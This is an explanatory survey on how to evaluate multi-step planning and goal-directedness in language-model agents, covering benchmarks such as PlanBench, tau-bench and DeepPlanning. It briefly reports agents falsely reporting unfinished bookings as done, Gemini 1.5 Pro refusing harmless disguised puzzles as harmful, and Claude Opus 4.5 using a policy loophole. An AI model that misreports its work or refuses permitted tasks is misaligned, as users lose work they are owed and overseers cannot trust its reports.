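# Evaluating multi-step planning and goal pursuit in instruction-tuned language models

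## What these tests measure and what each result can support

Companies now use language models to repair software, answer customers and book travel. These jobs take many steps, and one early mistake can spoil the rest. To test how well a model does such work, an evaluator gives it a task with a definite end state, lets it run and scores the result. People use that score to support quite different claims, such as that the model can plan or that a travel agency could safely hand its bookings over to it, but a single result rarely supports both.

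An invented example helps distinguish such statements. A traveller asks an AI system to book the cheapest three-night trip from Berlin to Lisbon that includes a hotel with at least three stars and costs no more than 900 euros in total.

### From text predictor to agent

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. It learns a lot about flights and hotels this way, but gains no particular tendency to act on a request. Given the Lisbon request, a model with only this training may well continue with a second traveller's request, because web pages often contain one such request after another.

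*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its text predictor GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to a range of prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, GPT-3 produced answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred the tuned model 85% of the time, but only 71% when the original had a few worked examples in its prompt, so some of GPT-3's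 apparent lack of ability was due to how people had prompted it.

Human rankings reward what raters like, which is a poor guide when a task has a right answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a different signal in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each problem in mathematics, coding or logic, the training program sampled 16 attempts from the model. A simple rule scored each attempt for a correct final answer and a correct format, and training pushed the model towards attempts that scored above the group's average. The rule ignored the content of the working. Even so, responses grew longer during training and began to include checks of earlier steps and alternative approaches. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This experimental version sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its working, so DeepSeek added demonstrations and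 preference training to produce the model it released as R1.

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning an instruction-tuned model trained further to write out long reasoning before it answers. For the Lisbon trip, it can use that reasoning to draft an itinerary, add up the cost, find that it is 40 euros over budget and start again. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) indicates how much this reasoning matters. Its 120 travel tasks require a minute-by-minute itinerary for several days with itemised costs, which a program checks against a database and the traveller's wishes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced a fully correct itinerary in 0.4% of cases with reasoning switched off and in 35.0% with reasoning set high. Any report that GPT-5.2 can or cannot plan a trip therefore has to include the reasoning setting.

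A model can write an itinerary, but to book anything it needs a harness (or scaffold), the software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described an early form of this loop. The model writes a thought and then an action, such as a search. The harness carries out the action and adds the result, called an observation, to the text, and the model writes its next thought from the whole record so far. A thought has no effect outside the text, but it shapes the next action. ReAct prompts with one or two worked examples beat systems trained on thousands of task instances by 34 percentage points on a text game of household tasks and by 10 points on a simulated web shop.

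A model in such a loop is an agent, and an agent's score measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 and Codex, a related model for programming, to plan household tasks such as making breakfast, with one worked example and no further training. The plans read well, but only 18% of them could be executed in a simulated household. Matching each step to the nearest permitted action and choosing a better example raised that to 79%, though human judges found the resulting plans somewhat less correct. Several studies over the next few years concluded that language models could not reliably solve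 even simple planning problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, overturned that conclusion for newer models. On 360 new problems modelled on an international planning competition, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. By July 2026, Chen and colleagues were studying agents on tasks that last for hours. They list failures that arise in long tasks, in which an agent loses track of an earlier decision, reports a half-finished job as done, or drifts from its goal.

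### Four claims about one trip

An evaluation of the Lisbon agent might support any of four claims: the model can write a valid plan, it can carry out a plan, it does so reliably, and it uses its abilities to pursue the goal in the request.

Suppose the model writes an itinerary with a flight out on Friday morning, a flight back on Monday evening and three nights in a three-star hotel, for 760 euros. If the flights exist, the hotel has a room on those nights and the sum is right, the run supports the claim about planning. Formal planning problems test the same thing, using a program to check each solution. The travel tasks of Zhang and colleagues also test only the plan, since the agent hands in an itinerary and buys nothing. One overlap in the timetable or one wrong sum makes the whole plan invalid. GPT-5.2 at its high setting met all of the traveller's particular wishes in 83.3% of cases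 and earned 88.5% of the marks for general feasibility, but only 35.0% of its itineraries were right throughout.

The agent then buys the flights, enters the hotel dates a day late, and reports that the trip is booked. The plan was valid but the execution failed, and anyone who read only the final message would miss the error. For this reason, Anthropic separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, whatever the agent's final message.

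*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) applies that principle. A language model plays a customer of an airline or a shop, and the agent uses booking tools under a written policy. At the end, a program checks that the database matches the one correct final state and that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. The paper acknowledges that this check can miss policy violations. For example, an agent could process a return without the explicit customer confirmation that the policy requires and still leave the database in the correct state.

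A run that ends with the right flights, the right hotel dates and 760 euros charged supports the claim about execution but provides little evidence for the claim about reliability. Over eight runs of the same request, the agent may succeed five times, book the wrong Monday twice and overshoot the budget once. An evaluator has to repeat the task to see that pattern. On the shop tasks in τ-bench, GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, succeeded in about 61% of single runs but had only about a 25% chance of succeeding in eight out of eight runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) holds that gains in capability do not automatically bring gains in reliability, so reliability needs its own tests.

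Finally, an agent asked for the cheapest trip might book a correct one in all eight runs, at 880 euros each time. Every run passes the budget check, but the transcripts show that the agent opened two hotel pages and took the first hotel that fitted. When asked separately for the cheapest three-star hotel in Lisbon on those dates, the same model compares forty and finds one that would have saved 150 euros. When booking the trip, the agent did not use an ability that would have served the traveller's goal.

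In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They measured it in a simulated world of blocks by comparing each model's performance on a whole task with the performance predicted from its results on the separate parts. Most of the models they tested, in the spring of 2025, were reasonably good at estimating a block's height from noisy measurements when that was the entire task, but did much worse when the estimate was one step towards building a tower. Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones may well behave differently, but a test that records only whether the tower stands, or whether a planned trip costs less than 900 euros, would not show whether they do.

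An agent can also score high on goal-directedness and still fail to plan a working trip. For example, an agent that uses all the ability it has may compare every hotel but exceed the budget because it adds up the bill wrongly.

### Capability and propensity

The last of these claims rests on a broader distinction between capability and propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a stricter philosophical definition, from Harding and Sharadin among others, under which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at something if it "tried". The quotation marks are sensible because it is far from clear what trying means for a language model.

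A failed run proves little because of the "if" in that definition. Suppose the Lisbon agent stops without a booking. The failure would count against its ability if it had brought everything it could to the task. But the failure alone doesn't establish that it did, because an agent that gave up after two hotel pages would also have left the database empty.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematical form. They start from a standard model in psychometrics, the statistics of mental testing, in which the chance of success on an item is

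P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. Propensities behave differently, because too much of a tendency can do as much damage as too little. For these the researchers multiply two such curves:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

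In the second formula, θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ falls between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The factor A scales the peak of the curve to 1. If u goes to infinity, so that too much of the tendency never lowers the chance of success, the second formula reduces to the first.

Risk aversion, one of the tendencies they studied, applies easily to the Lisbon trip. An agent with too little of it buys a non-refundable flight before checking that any suitable hotel has a room. An agent with too much never completes a payment. Neither produces a valid trip, and neither does an agent that cannot add up prices. If the evaluator records only "failed", the record doesn't show which of these three problems caused the failure.

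To get around this, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote questions easy enough that ability would not limit the score, and varied the range of tendency that would still score well on each one. They tested six families of models. Tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and tendency and ability together predicted it better than either did alone. The team had deliberately pushed the models towards one end or the other of each scale, so the results are good evidence that the method detects induced tendencies but weaker evidence that it detects the slighter ones a model has by default.

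A model may also fail because of the test rather than a lack of ability. Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, an underlying capacity, from *performance*, its expression on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question. A model can similarly fail because of the format of its answer. The book adds that one success does not establish a capacity either. That seems right in general, but a model is unlikely to find a correct booking among hundreds of flights and hotels by luck, so in such tasks a success is more informative than a failure.

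Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a failure that closely resembles the Lisbon case. In a successor to τ-bench, a customer wants to change a basic-economy booking. The airline does not allow changes to that class of ticket, so the benchmark's designers counted a refusal as the correct response. Claude Opus 4.5 found that the policy did permit a change of cabin, so it upgraded the ticket first and then changed the flights. The benchmark scored the run as a failure. Whether the model deserves credit is arguable, since the announcement calls the workaround legitimate and Anthropic's guide to evals calls it a loophole, but the score is not evidence that the model cannot plan.

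*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that even consistent failure may reflect limited capability and not an absence of goal-directed behaviour. Repeating the same test does not distinguish between these explanations, so the evaluator has to change something between runs, for instance by testing one part of the task alone. If the agent finds the cheap hotel when that is the whole request, but misses it when the hotel is one item in a trip, inability to find cheap hotels is no longer a good explanation. This does not show that the agent was unwilling, since the longer task may have made the search harder.

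## Setting planning problems whose answers can be checked

Of the four claims about the Lisbon trip, the easiest to test strictly is that a model can write a valid plan. An evaluator can state a problem precisely enough for a program to check whether a plan works, so nobody has to judge how sensible the answer sounds. Many tests of planning in language models borrow such problems, along with the programs that solve them and check the solutions, from automated planning, a branch of AI decades older than language models.

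### Classical planning and PDDL

A classical planning problem describes a simple kind of world. There is one agent, every action has a single certain result, and the agent knows everything relevant from the start. The description has five parts:

- objects, such as trucks, packages and cities;
- predicates, which are properties and relations that can hold among objects, such as a truck being in a city;
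- actions, each with preconditions (facts that must hold before the agent can take it) and effects (facts that it makes true or false);
- an initial state, which lists the facts that hold at the start;
- a goal, which lists the facts that must hold at the end.

Let s be the set of facts that hold now. The agent can take an action a only if all of its preconditions are in s. The next state is then

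s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a),

where del(a) contains the facts that the action makes false and add(a) the facts that it makes true. A plan is valid if the preconditions of every action hold when its turn comes and the goal holds after the last one.

Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file defines the predicates and actions, and a task file gives the objects, initial state and goal. One domain file can therefore serve thousands of tasks, which a program can generate at any size.

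The best-known domain is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time. It can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, unstack a block from another block, or stack it on another block. The last of these actions looks like this in PDDL:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
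               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

A block is clear when nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it. The hand can stack x on y only when y is clear and the hand is holding x. Afterwards, x is on y, the hand is empty, and y is no longer clear.

### A three-block problem

Suppose block C sits on block A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. This plan works:

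| Step | Action | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | C is on A, C is clear, hand is empty | hand holds C, A is clear |
| 2 | put down C | hand holds C | C is on the table and clear |
| 3 | pick up B | B is on the table and clear, hand is empty | hand holds B |
| 4 | stack B on C | hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C |
| 5 | pick up A | A is on the table and clear, hand is empty | hand holds A |
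| 6 | stack A on B | hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B, and the goal holds |

The validator rejects a tempting alternative that takes the two parts of the goal in the order the problem lists them: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B, pick up B, stack B on C. The first four steps are legal and put A on B as required, but step 5 fails because B must be clear to be picked up, and A is sitting on it. The two plans consist of the same six actions in different orders, so a person skimming them could easily accept both.

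A plan can also fail when every step is legal. If the valid plan stopped after step 4, A would still be on the table.

VAL, the usual validator for PDDL, reports the first failing step and the preconditions that did not hold. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) used these reports to sort the failures of four older models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families. When the models had to write a whole plan in advance, 89% of the failed plans contained an illegal action. Plans that were legal throughout but missed the goal were much rarer, a difference that a success rate alone would not show.

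### What the evaluator has to decide

An evaluator can ask for whole plans or test the skills that go into them. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), an early benchmark of planning for language models, does both. Its eight kinds of test include writing a plan, judging a given plan, predicting the state that follows a series of actions, and replanning after an unexpected change. GPT-4 judged plans correctly in 58.6% of cases but wrote valid ones in 34.3%.

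ACPBench goes further in splitting planning into parts. Its questions are yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so a model can guess some of the answers. Its successor, ACPBench Hard, has 1,040 open-ended questions of eight kinds. In one kind, the model must list the actions that are possible in a given state. In another, it must name a fact that no sequence of actions could make true.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, asked whether one underlying ability could explain the scores on all eight. A model with two abilities fitted better:

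P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Here σ is the S-shaped curve from psychometrics, θ₁ and θ₂ are a language model's two abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are the difficulty of the question on each. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. One ability covers local questions, such as whether an action is legal and what follows from it, and it grew with model size and with reasoning. The other covers what is reachable and which facts must hold at some point in every valid plan, and it barely changed. The largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, so this plateau may well not hold for the leading models. Still, it is a good reason to report the eight scores separately, since their average can rise while some do not.

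The evaluator must also decide whether to accept any valid plan. In one example from Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4 unnecessarily takes a red block off a blue one and uses six steps where four would do, but the validator still accepts the plan. If length or cost matters, the evaluator also needs to know the best possible plan. A valid plan can then be scored by dividing the shortest possible length by the plan's length.

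Some problems should have no solution, because otherwise a model that always produces a plan loses no points for doing so. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on 100 Blocksworld problems made unsolvable by adding an unsatisfiable condition to their goals. The model recognised 27 as impossible, wrote a full plan for 54, and returned an empty plan without explanation for the rest. Tests should also count how often a model calls solvable problems impossible. When the researchers replaced the names in the problems with random strings, o1-preview did this for 11.5% of the solvable ones.

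Contamination is another concern, because a correct answer may be recall if the problem and its solution were in the training text. The risk is serious for Blocksworld, which has been a standard example in AI since the 1970s, and for any fixed test set on the public web. Generating new instances rules out recall of a particular plan, but not of a general method for the domain. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues therefore also wrote two new domains, one about hospital beds and one about server loads. These were not systematically harder for their four models than the classical domains, which suggests that the models' scores did not depend mainly on familiarity.

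Running a classical planner on the same instances shows how hard they are. Fast Downward, a widely used planner, solved all 600 problems in PlanBench's Blocksworld set in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. A language model that solves nearly all of them has therefore shown that it can solve easy planning problems.

Finally, the evaluator can obfuscate the problem by changing its names but keeping its structure. PlanBench offers two obfuscated versions. One, known as Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the names with misleading words, among which *AlgoPilot* (2026) lists "attack", "succumb" and "overcome". The other replaces them with random strings of letters and digits. A classical planner treats the original and both obfuscated versions as the same problem. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues disguised the objects but kept the action names, because they argued that meaningless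 actions would test symbol manipulation rather than planning in natural language. That choice is reasonable for predicting how a model will handle a travel request, though obfuscation is more useful for studying how the model gets its answers.

### From GPT-4 to Gemini 3

GPT-4 wrote valid plans for 34.3% of the 600 Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks and need at most 16 steps. When the problems used misleading names, it wrote valid plans for 4.3%. By September 2024, the best model without long reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B, had reached 62.6% on the plain version, but no such model had reached 5% on the version with misleading names.

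Valmeekam and colleagues then tested o1-preview, which solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings. In a follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in Logistics, a domain of trucks and aeroplanes, where o1-preview fell from 94% to 52%. It also did worse on larger problems, solving 23.6% of 110 plain Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks. It cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4.

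Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set a much harder test in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (November 2025). They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, 360 in all, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model received the PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes and two worked examples from other domains. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked the result. The researchers then repeated the test with all names replaced by random strings.

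The baseline was LAMA, a strong planner that looks for any valid plan, not necessarily the shortest. It ran on a single processor core with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain. LAMA's results are the same with and without the disguise.

| Domain | LAMA | GPT-5 plain | GPT-5 disguised | Gemini 2.5 Pro plain | Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised | DeepSeek R1 plain | DeepSeek R1 disguised |
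|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 21 | 12 | 21 | 28 | 19 | 3 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 38 | 33 | 38 | 25 | 33 | 28 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 | 28 | 23 | 9 | 27 | 14 |
| Rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 15 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Spanner | 15 | 45 | 38 | 30 | 39 | 38 | 34 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 27 | 16 | 9 |
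| Total | 204 | 205 | 152 | 155 | 146 | 157 | 93 |

GPT-5's one-task lead over LAMA comes entirely from two domains, Childsnack and Spanner. In the other six, LAMA solved 171 tasks and GPT-5 solved 122. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way path and must collect enough single-use spanners to tighten the nuts at the end. LAMA's search performs poorly in this domain, while GPT-5 solved all 45 tasks, probably because it found a rule that would be obvious to a person, such as picking up every spanner on the way. In Rovers, where several vehicles divide up scientific work, LAMA solved more than twice as many tasks as GPT-5. The near-tie in the totals therefore depends on which domains the test included, and a different eight could have put either system well ahead.

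Under obfuscation, Gemini solved only nine fewer tasks in total, but this net change combines losses in four domains with gains in the other four. With one attempt per task, some of these changes must be due to chance.

Several of the language models' valid plans have more than 500 steps, and a single illegal step would have made any of them invalid. However, the models needed far more hardware than LAMA. DeepSeek R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. The experiments cost about $100 for GPT-5 and $9 for R1, while Gemini ran on Google's free tier.

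In the same researchers' later comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro overtook the best planner. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, looked at the quality of the plans as well. The team works at Google DeepMind and tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems with a special structure. In the series called Harvest, each tower hides one target block, and the model must dig out all the targets and build them into a new tower. The shortest plan then has a simple formula:

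C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(n − 1),

where depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of target b and n is the number of targets. Each covering block costs two actions, one to unstack it and one to put it down, and each target after the first costs two more to pick up and stack. With two targets under seven and three blocks, the shortest plan has 2·10 + 2 = 22 steps.

LAMA began to struggle at about 25 targets. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100, and wrote valid plans for about 58% of the series. The paper describes the model as tracking the optimum with near-perfect precision, which is hard to reconcile with its report that Gemini solved only 21% of the Harvest problems optimally. The design also suits a model that works through one tower at a time, because digging in one tower never interferes with another. When each tower held two targets, the success rate stayed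 about the same, but Gemini found a shortest plan for only 10% of problems, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

### Do models retrieve plans or construct them?

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that language models do not plan at all. It argues that a model performs approximate retrieval, producing something that resembles the plans in its training text without working out whether the steps fit together.

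Part of the argument is that searching for a plan takes longer on harder problems, but a language model takes the same time to produce its next token however hard the question is, so it cannot be searching. Another part is about why people think otherwise. Planning requires knowing the available actions and being able to combine them so that one step does not undo another. Models have plenty of the knowledge, and a wedding plan from a model looks convincing because nobody checks whether its steps interfere.

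The experimental evidence came from models up to GPT-4o. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that, on average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid. Performance improved when the researchers relaxed the rules so that actions no longer interfered with one another, and it collapsed when they changed the names used in the problems. Asking GPT-4 to criticise its own answers to graph-colouring puzzles made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct solutions. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore proposed using language models to generate candidate plans and an external validator to check them.

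For those models the argument was strong, and one later experiment supports it particularly well. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a dictionary in the prompt that translated the odd names back to the ordinary ones, and GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the disguised problems. If the model could reason about Blocksworld and was merely confused by the names, the dictionary should have closed most of the gap.

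Reasoning models weaken the premise of this argument because, although the time per token may be constant, they write more tokens when a problem is harder. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, across all their series of problems. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati themselves moved toward this view in 2024, when they called o1 an "approximate reasoner" to distinguish it from the "approximate retrievers" before it.

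The drop under obfuscation still appears in the newer data. It proves that a model draws on names, though people often cite it as proof of retrieval. The obfuscated problem has the same states, legal actions and shortest plan as the original, so the planning is no harder. GPT-5 lost 53 of its 205 solved tasks under obfuscation, too many to attribute to chance.

But a model can depend on names in several ways. A model that constructs its plans step by step may find it harder to keep track of hundreds of random strings than of blocks and tables. It should then need more reasoning to reach the same result, and there are signs that it does. Gemini 2.5 Pro used substantially more reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks it solved. *EvoPlan* (2026), which combines a language model with a validator, reports that misleading names lengthened Qwen3-32B's reasoning, so that it needed a larger token budget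 to do well. Under a fixed budget, part of a drop in performance may come from the model running out of tokens. A disguise can also cause failures unrelated to planning. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery Blocksworld problems on the ground that doing so would be harmful.

The disguised problems that models do solve are better evidence of whether they only retrieve plans. GPT-5 wrote valid plans for 152 newly generated tasks in which every name was a random string. No text on the web contains those plans or anything that looks like them, so models of this generation are doing more than retrieval.

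A weaker version of the claim may still hold, in which a model recognises Blocksworld under its disguise, recalls the usual method (clear the towers, then build) and applies it to the new instance. Bohnet and colleagues tried to prevent this by recasting their problems as operations on an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or towers. Gemini 3 Pro still found shortest plans for large problems, but began to fail intermittently at about 90 targets and failed consistently beyond 150. Its longer plans for towers with two targets also look like a familiar method applied where it no longer fits well. Carrying out a known method correctly over hundreds of steps is still planning in the sense that a validator can test. It is much less clear from these experiments whether the models can also find a good method in a domain unlike anything in their training, since every domain tested is either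 classical or a thinly disguised classical one.

### Checking plans in ordinary language

Unlike a PDDL problem, the Lisbon request does not list the legal actions, and it leaves some conditions unstated, such as that the traveller cannot be in two places at once. To check an answer, the evaluator has to turn both the stated and unstated conditions into tests.

TravelPlanner, an influential benchmark published in 2024, requires models to plan an itinerary of three to seven days using a large collection of flights, restaurants and places to stay. Early success rates were in single digits, according to *MA-Bench* (2026), but they have since risen considerably, even for small models. In one recent experiment, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model satisfied every condition in 28.9% of cases, and in 46.9% after further training on 300 planning problems from another source.

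Valmeekam and colleagues object that benchmarks of this kind test scheduling more than planning. The model chooses items and fits them into limited time and money, whereas in Blocksworld each action changes which actions are possible next. Classical planning is also computationally harder in general. A good itinerary is therefore weak evidence that a model could solve Sokoban, though the itinerary is what matters to a travel agency.

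DeepPlanning, the 2026 benchmark behind GPT-5.2's itineraries, builds its tasks backwards from solutions. Zhang and colleagues start from a skeleton such as a destination and dates, add personal wishes, and then add obstacles that the agent can discover only by looking, such as a museum that closes on the day of the visit. They adjust the database until exactly one best solution remains, and a language model turns the result into a natural-sounding request. To score a travel plan, another language model converts the itinerary into a fixed format, and code then checks it. The code runs 21 general feasibility checks, including opening hours, travel times and sums, and one check for each personal wish. An error in the conversion could make a good plan fail, so this method is a little less reliable than VAL.

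The benchmark also has 120 shopping tasks, in which the agent must fill a basket within a budget and make the best use of coupons. The code compares the basket with the correct one. GPT-5.2 chose 84.8% of the right products but got the whole basket right in only 54.2% of cases. The researchers read 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5 and found that the most common errors, in both travel and shopping, were failures to fit the parts of a plan together, such as overlapping appointments or a missed combination of coupons. In travel, the agent also often overlooked limits the request hadn't mentioned, for example by booking a flight for four people when only two seats were left.

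*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. Its 467 test problems span more than 30 types, including staff rosters, delivery routes and emergency response. The prompt contains all the information needed, so the model needs no tools and cannot fail because it did not search. Each problem comes with a checklist. The best model, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, met 92.4% of the items on average but met every item in only 63.2% of cases.

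The researchers interpret this gap as a failure to integrate locally correct decisions into a consistent whole. Some of the gap would be expected even without a special weakness at integration. If a plan had six requirements and a model met each one independently 92.4% of the time, it would meet all six only about 62% of the time. The researchers' breakdown of errors is more informative. About two thirds of GPT-5.4's failures were wrong calculations or assignments, while in 15% it left out a requirement and in 11% it lost track of a changing situation.

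PlanningBench trades some certainty for breadth by using a language model, GPT-oss-120b, to judge whether a plan meets each item. GPT-oss-120b may make mistakes on the same sums and timetables that the tested models get wrong, and it is weaker than several of those models. A score of 63% from this judge is therefore less reliable than the same score from VAL.

Another option is to translate the request into PDDL, then use a planner to find a plan and a validator to check it. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 produce usable PDDL for nearly all problems in most classical settings. But a validator only checks a plan against the problem it receives, so if the translation omits the budget, the validator will approve a trip that costs too much. The same study found that translations into PDDL 2.1, which adds the numbers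 and durations needed for a trip with prices and departure times, often ran without error but did not match the structure of the intended problem.

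## Telling a bad plan from a slip in carrying it out

The Lisbon agent that entered its hotel dates a day late had a valid plan but slipped in carrying it out. An agent that misread the arrival time and planned a Saturday check-in would have made the same reservation, so one cannot tell from the final state whether the plan or its execution failed. Better planning would help only the agent that misread the arrival time.

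A transcript does not always show whether a model planned badly or slipped in carrying out its plan. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes an attempt by a small model, Qwen3-4B, at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player must move a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven disks take 127. The model made 22 correct moves, then tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued to make illegal moves and reported at move 63 that every disk had arrived. *BeyondBench* classifies this as a failure of state management, meaning the model lost track of where the disks were. That is plausible, but the shortest solution for six disks takes exactly 63 moves, so the model may also have been following a wrong plan.

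### How small errors compound

Suppose a model knows the right plan and carries out each step correctly with probability p. If the steps are independent and the model never repairs a mistake, its chance of getting through H steps is

P(success) = p × p × … × p = p^H.

To find the length that the model completes with probability s, set p^H = s and take logarithms. This gives H·ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

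If s is 0.5, an even chance of success, a model with 99% step accuracy gets through about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% gets through about 693. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.693/(1 − p), so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the run about ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that single-step tests hide this gain. A rise from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on such a test. Requiring a higher chance of success shortens the run. At 99% step accuracy, a model has an 80% chance of completing 22 steps.

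The formula assumes a constant failure rate, as do some models of how long a task an agent can finish. It also assumes that errors are permanent. If an agent notices and repairs a fraction r of its errors, its effective error rate falls to (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent with 99% step accuracy that repairs nine out of ten errors would last 693 steps instead of 69.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for such repairs in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents repair their mistakes. Another limitation is that a language model, Claude, did the annotation. The findings are still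 a good reason to search for the cause of a failure well before the step where the failure becomes visible.

Step accuracy can also vary widely within one task. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) studied Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue checkers on a line must swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the one empty space or jump into it over a single checker of the other colour, and the solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The researchers gave models a rule for choosing each move. For every move, they made a new call, showed the model only the current board, and chose the move by a vote among several answers. GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, solved every puzzle with 14 checkers a side, none with 15, and 96% with 16.

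No single value of p could produce that pattern. On a few boards, GPT-5.2 was wrong more than half the time, so voting selected the wrong answer. On the hardest boards the researchers inspected, the model usually added an extra checker to a long row of identical ones. If a model always fails one step of a 255-step puzzle and gets the rest right, its average step accuracy is 99.6%. The formula then predicts that 37% of runs will succeed, but none do.

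### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a sudden collapse in reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* and suggested that it might be a fundamental barrier. They used four puzzles of adjustable size: the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, a version of Blocksworld, and River Crossing. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

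A simulator checked every move. The study mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both using long reasoning, to their counterparts without it. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to almost zero.

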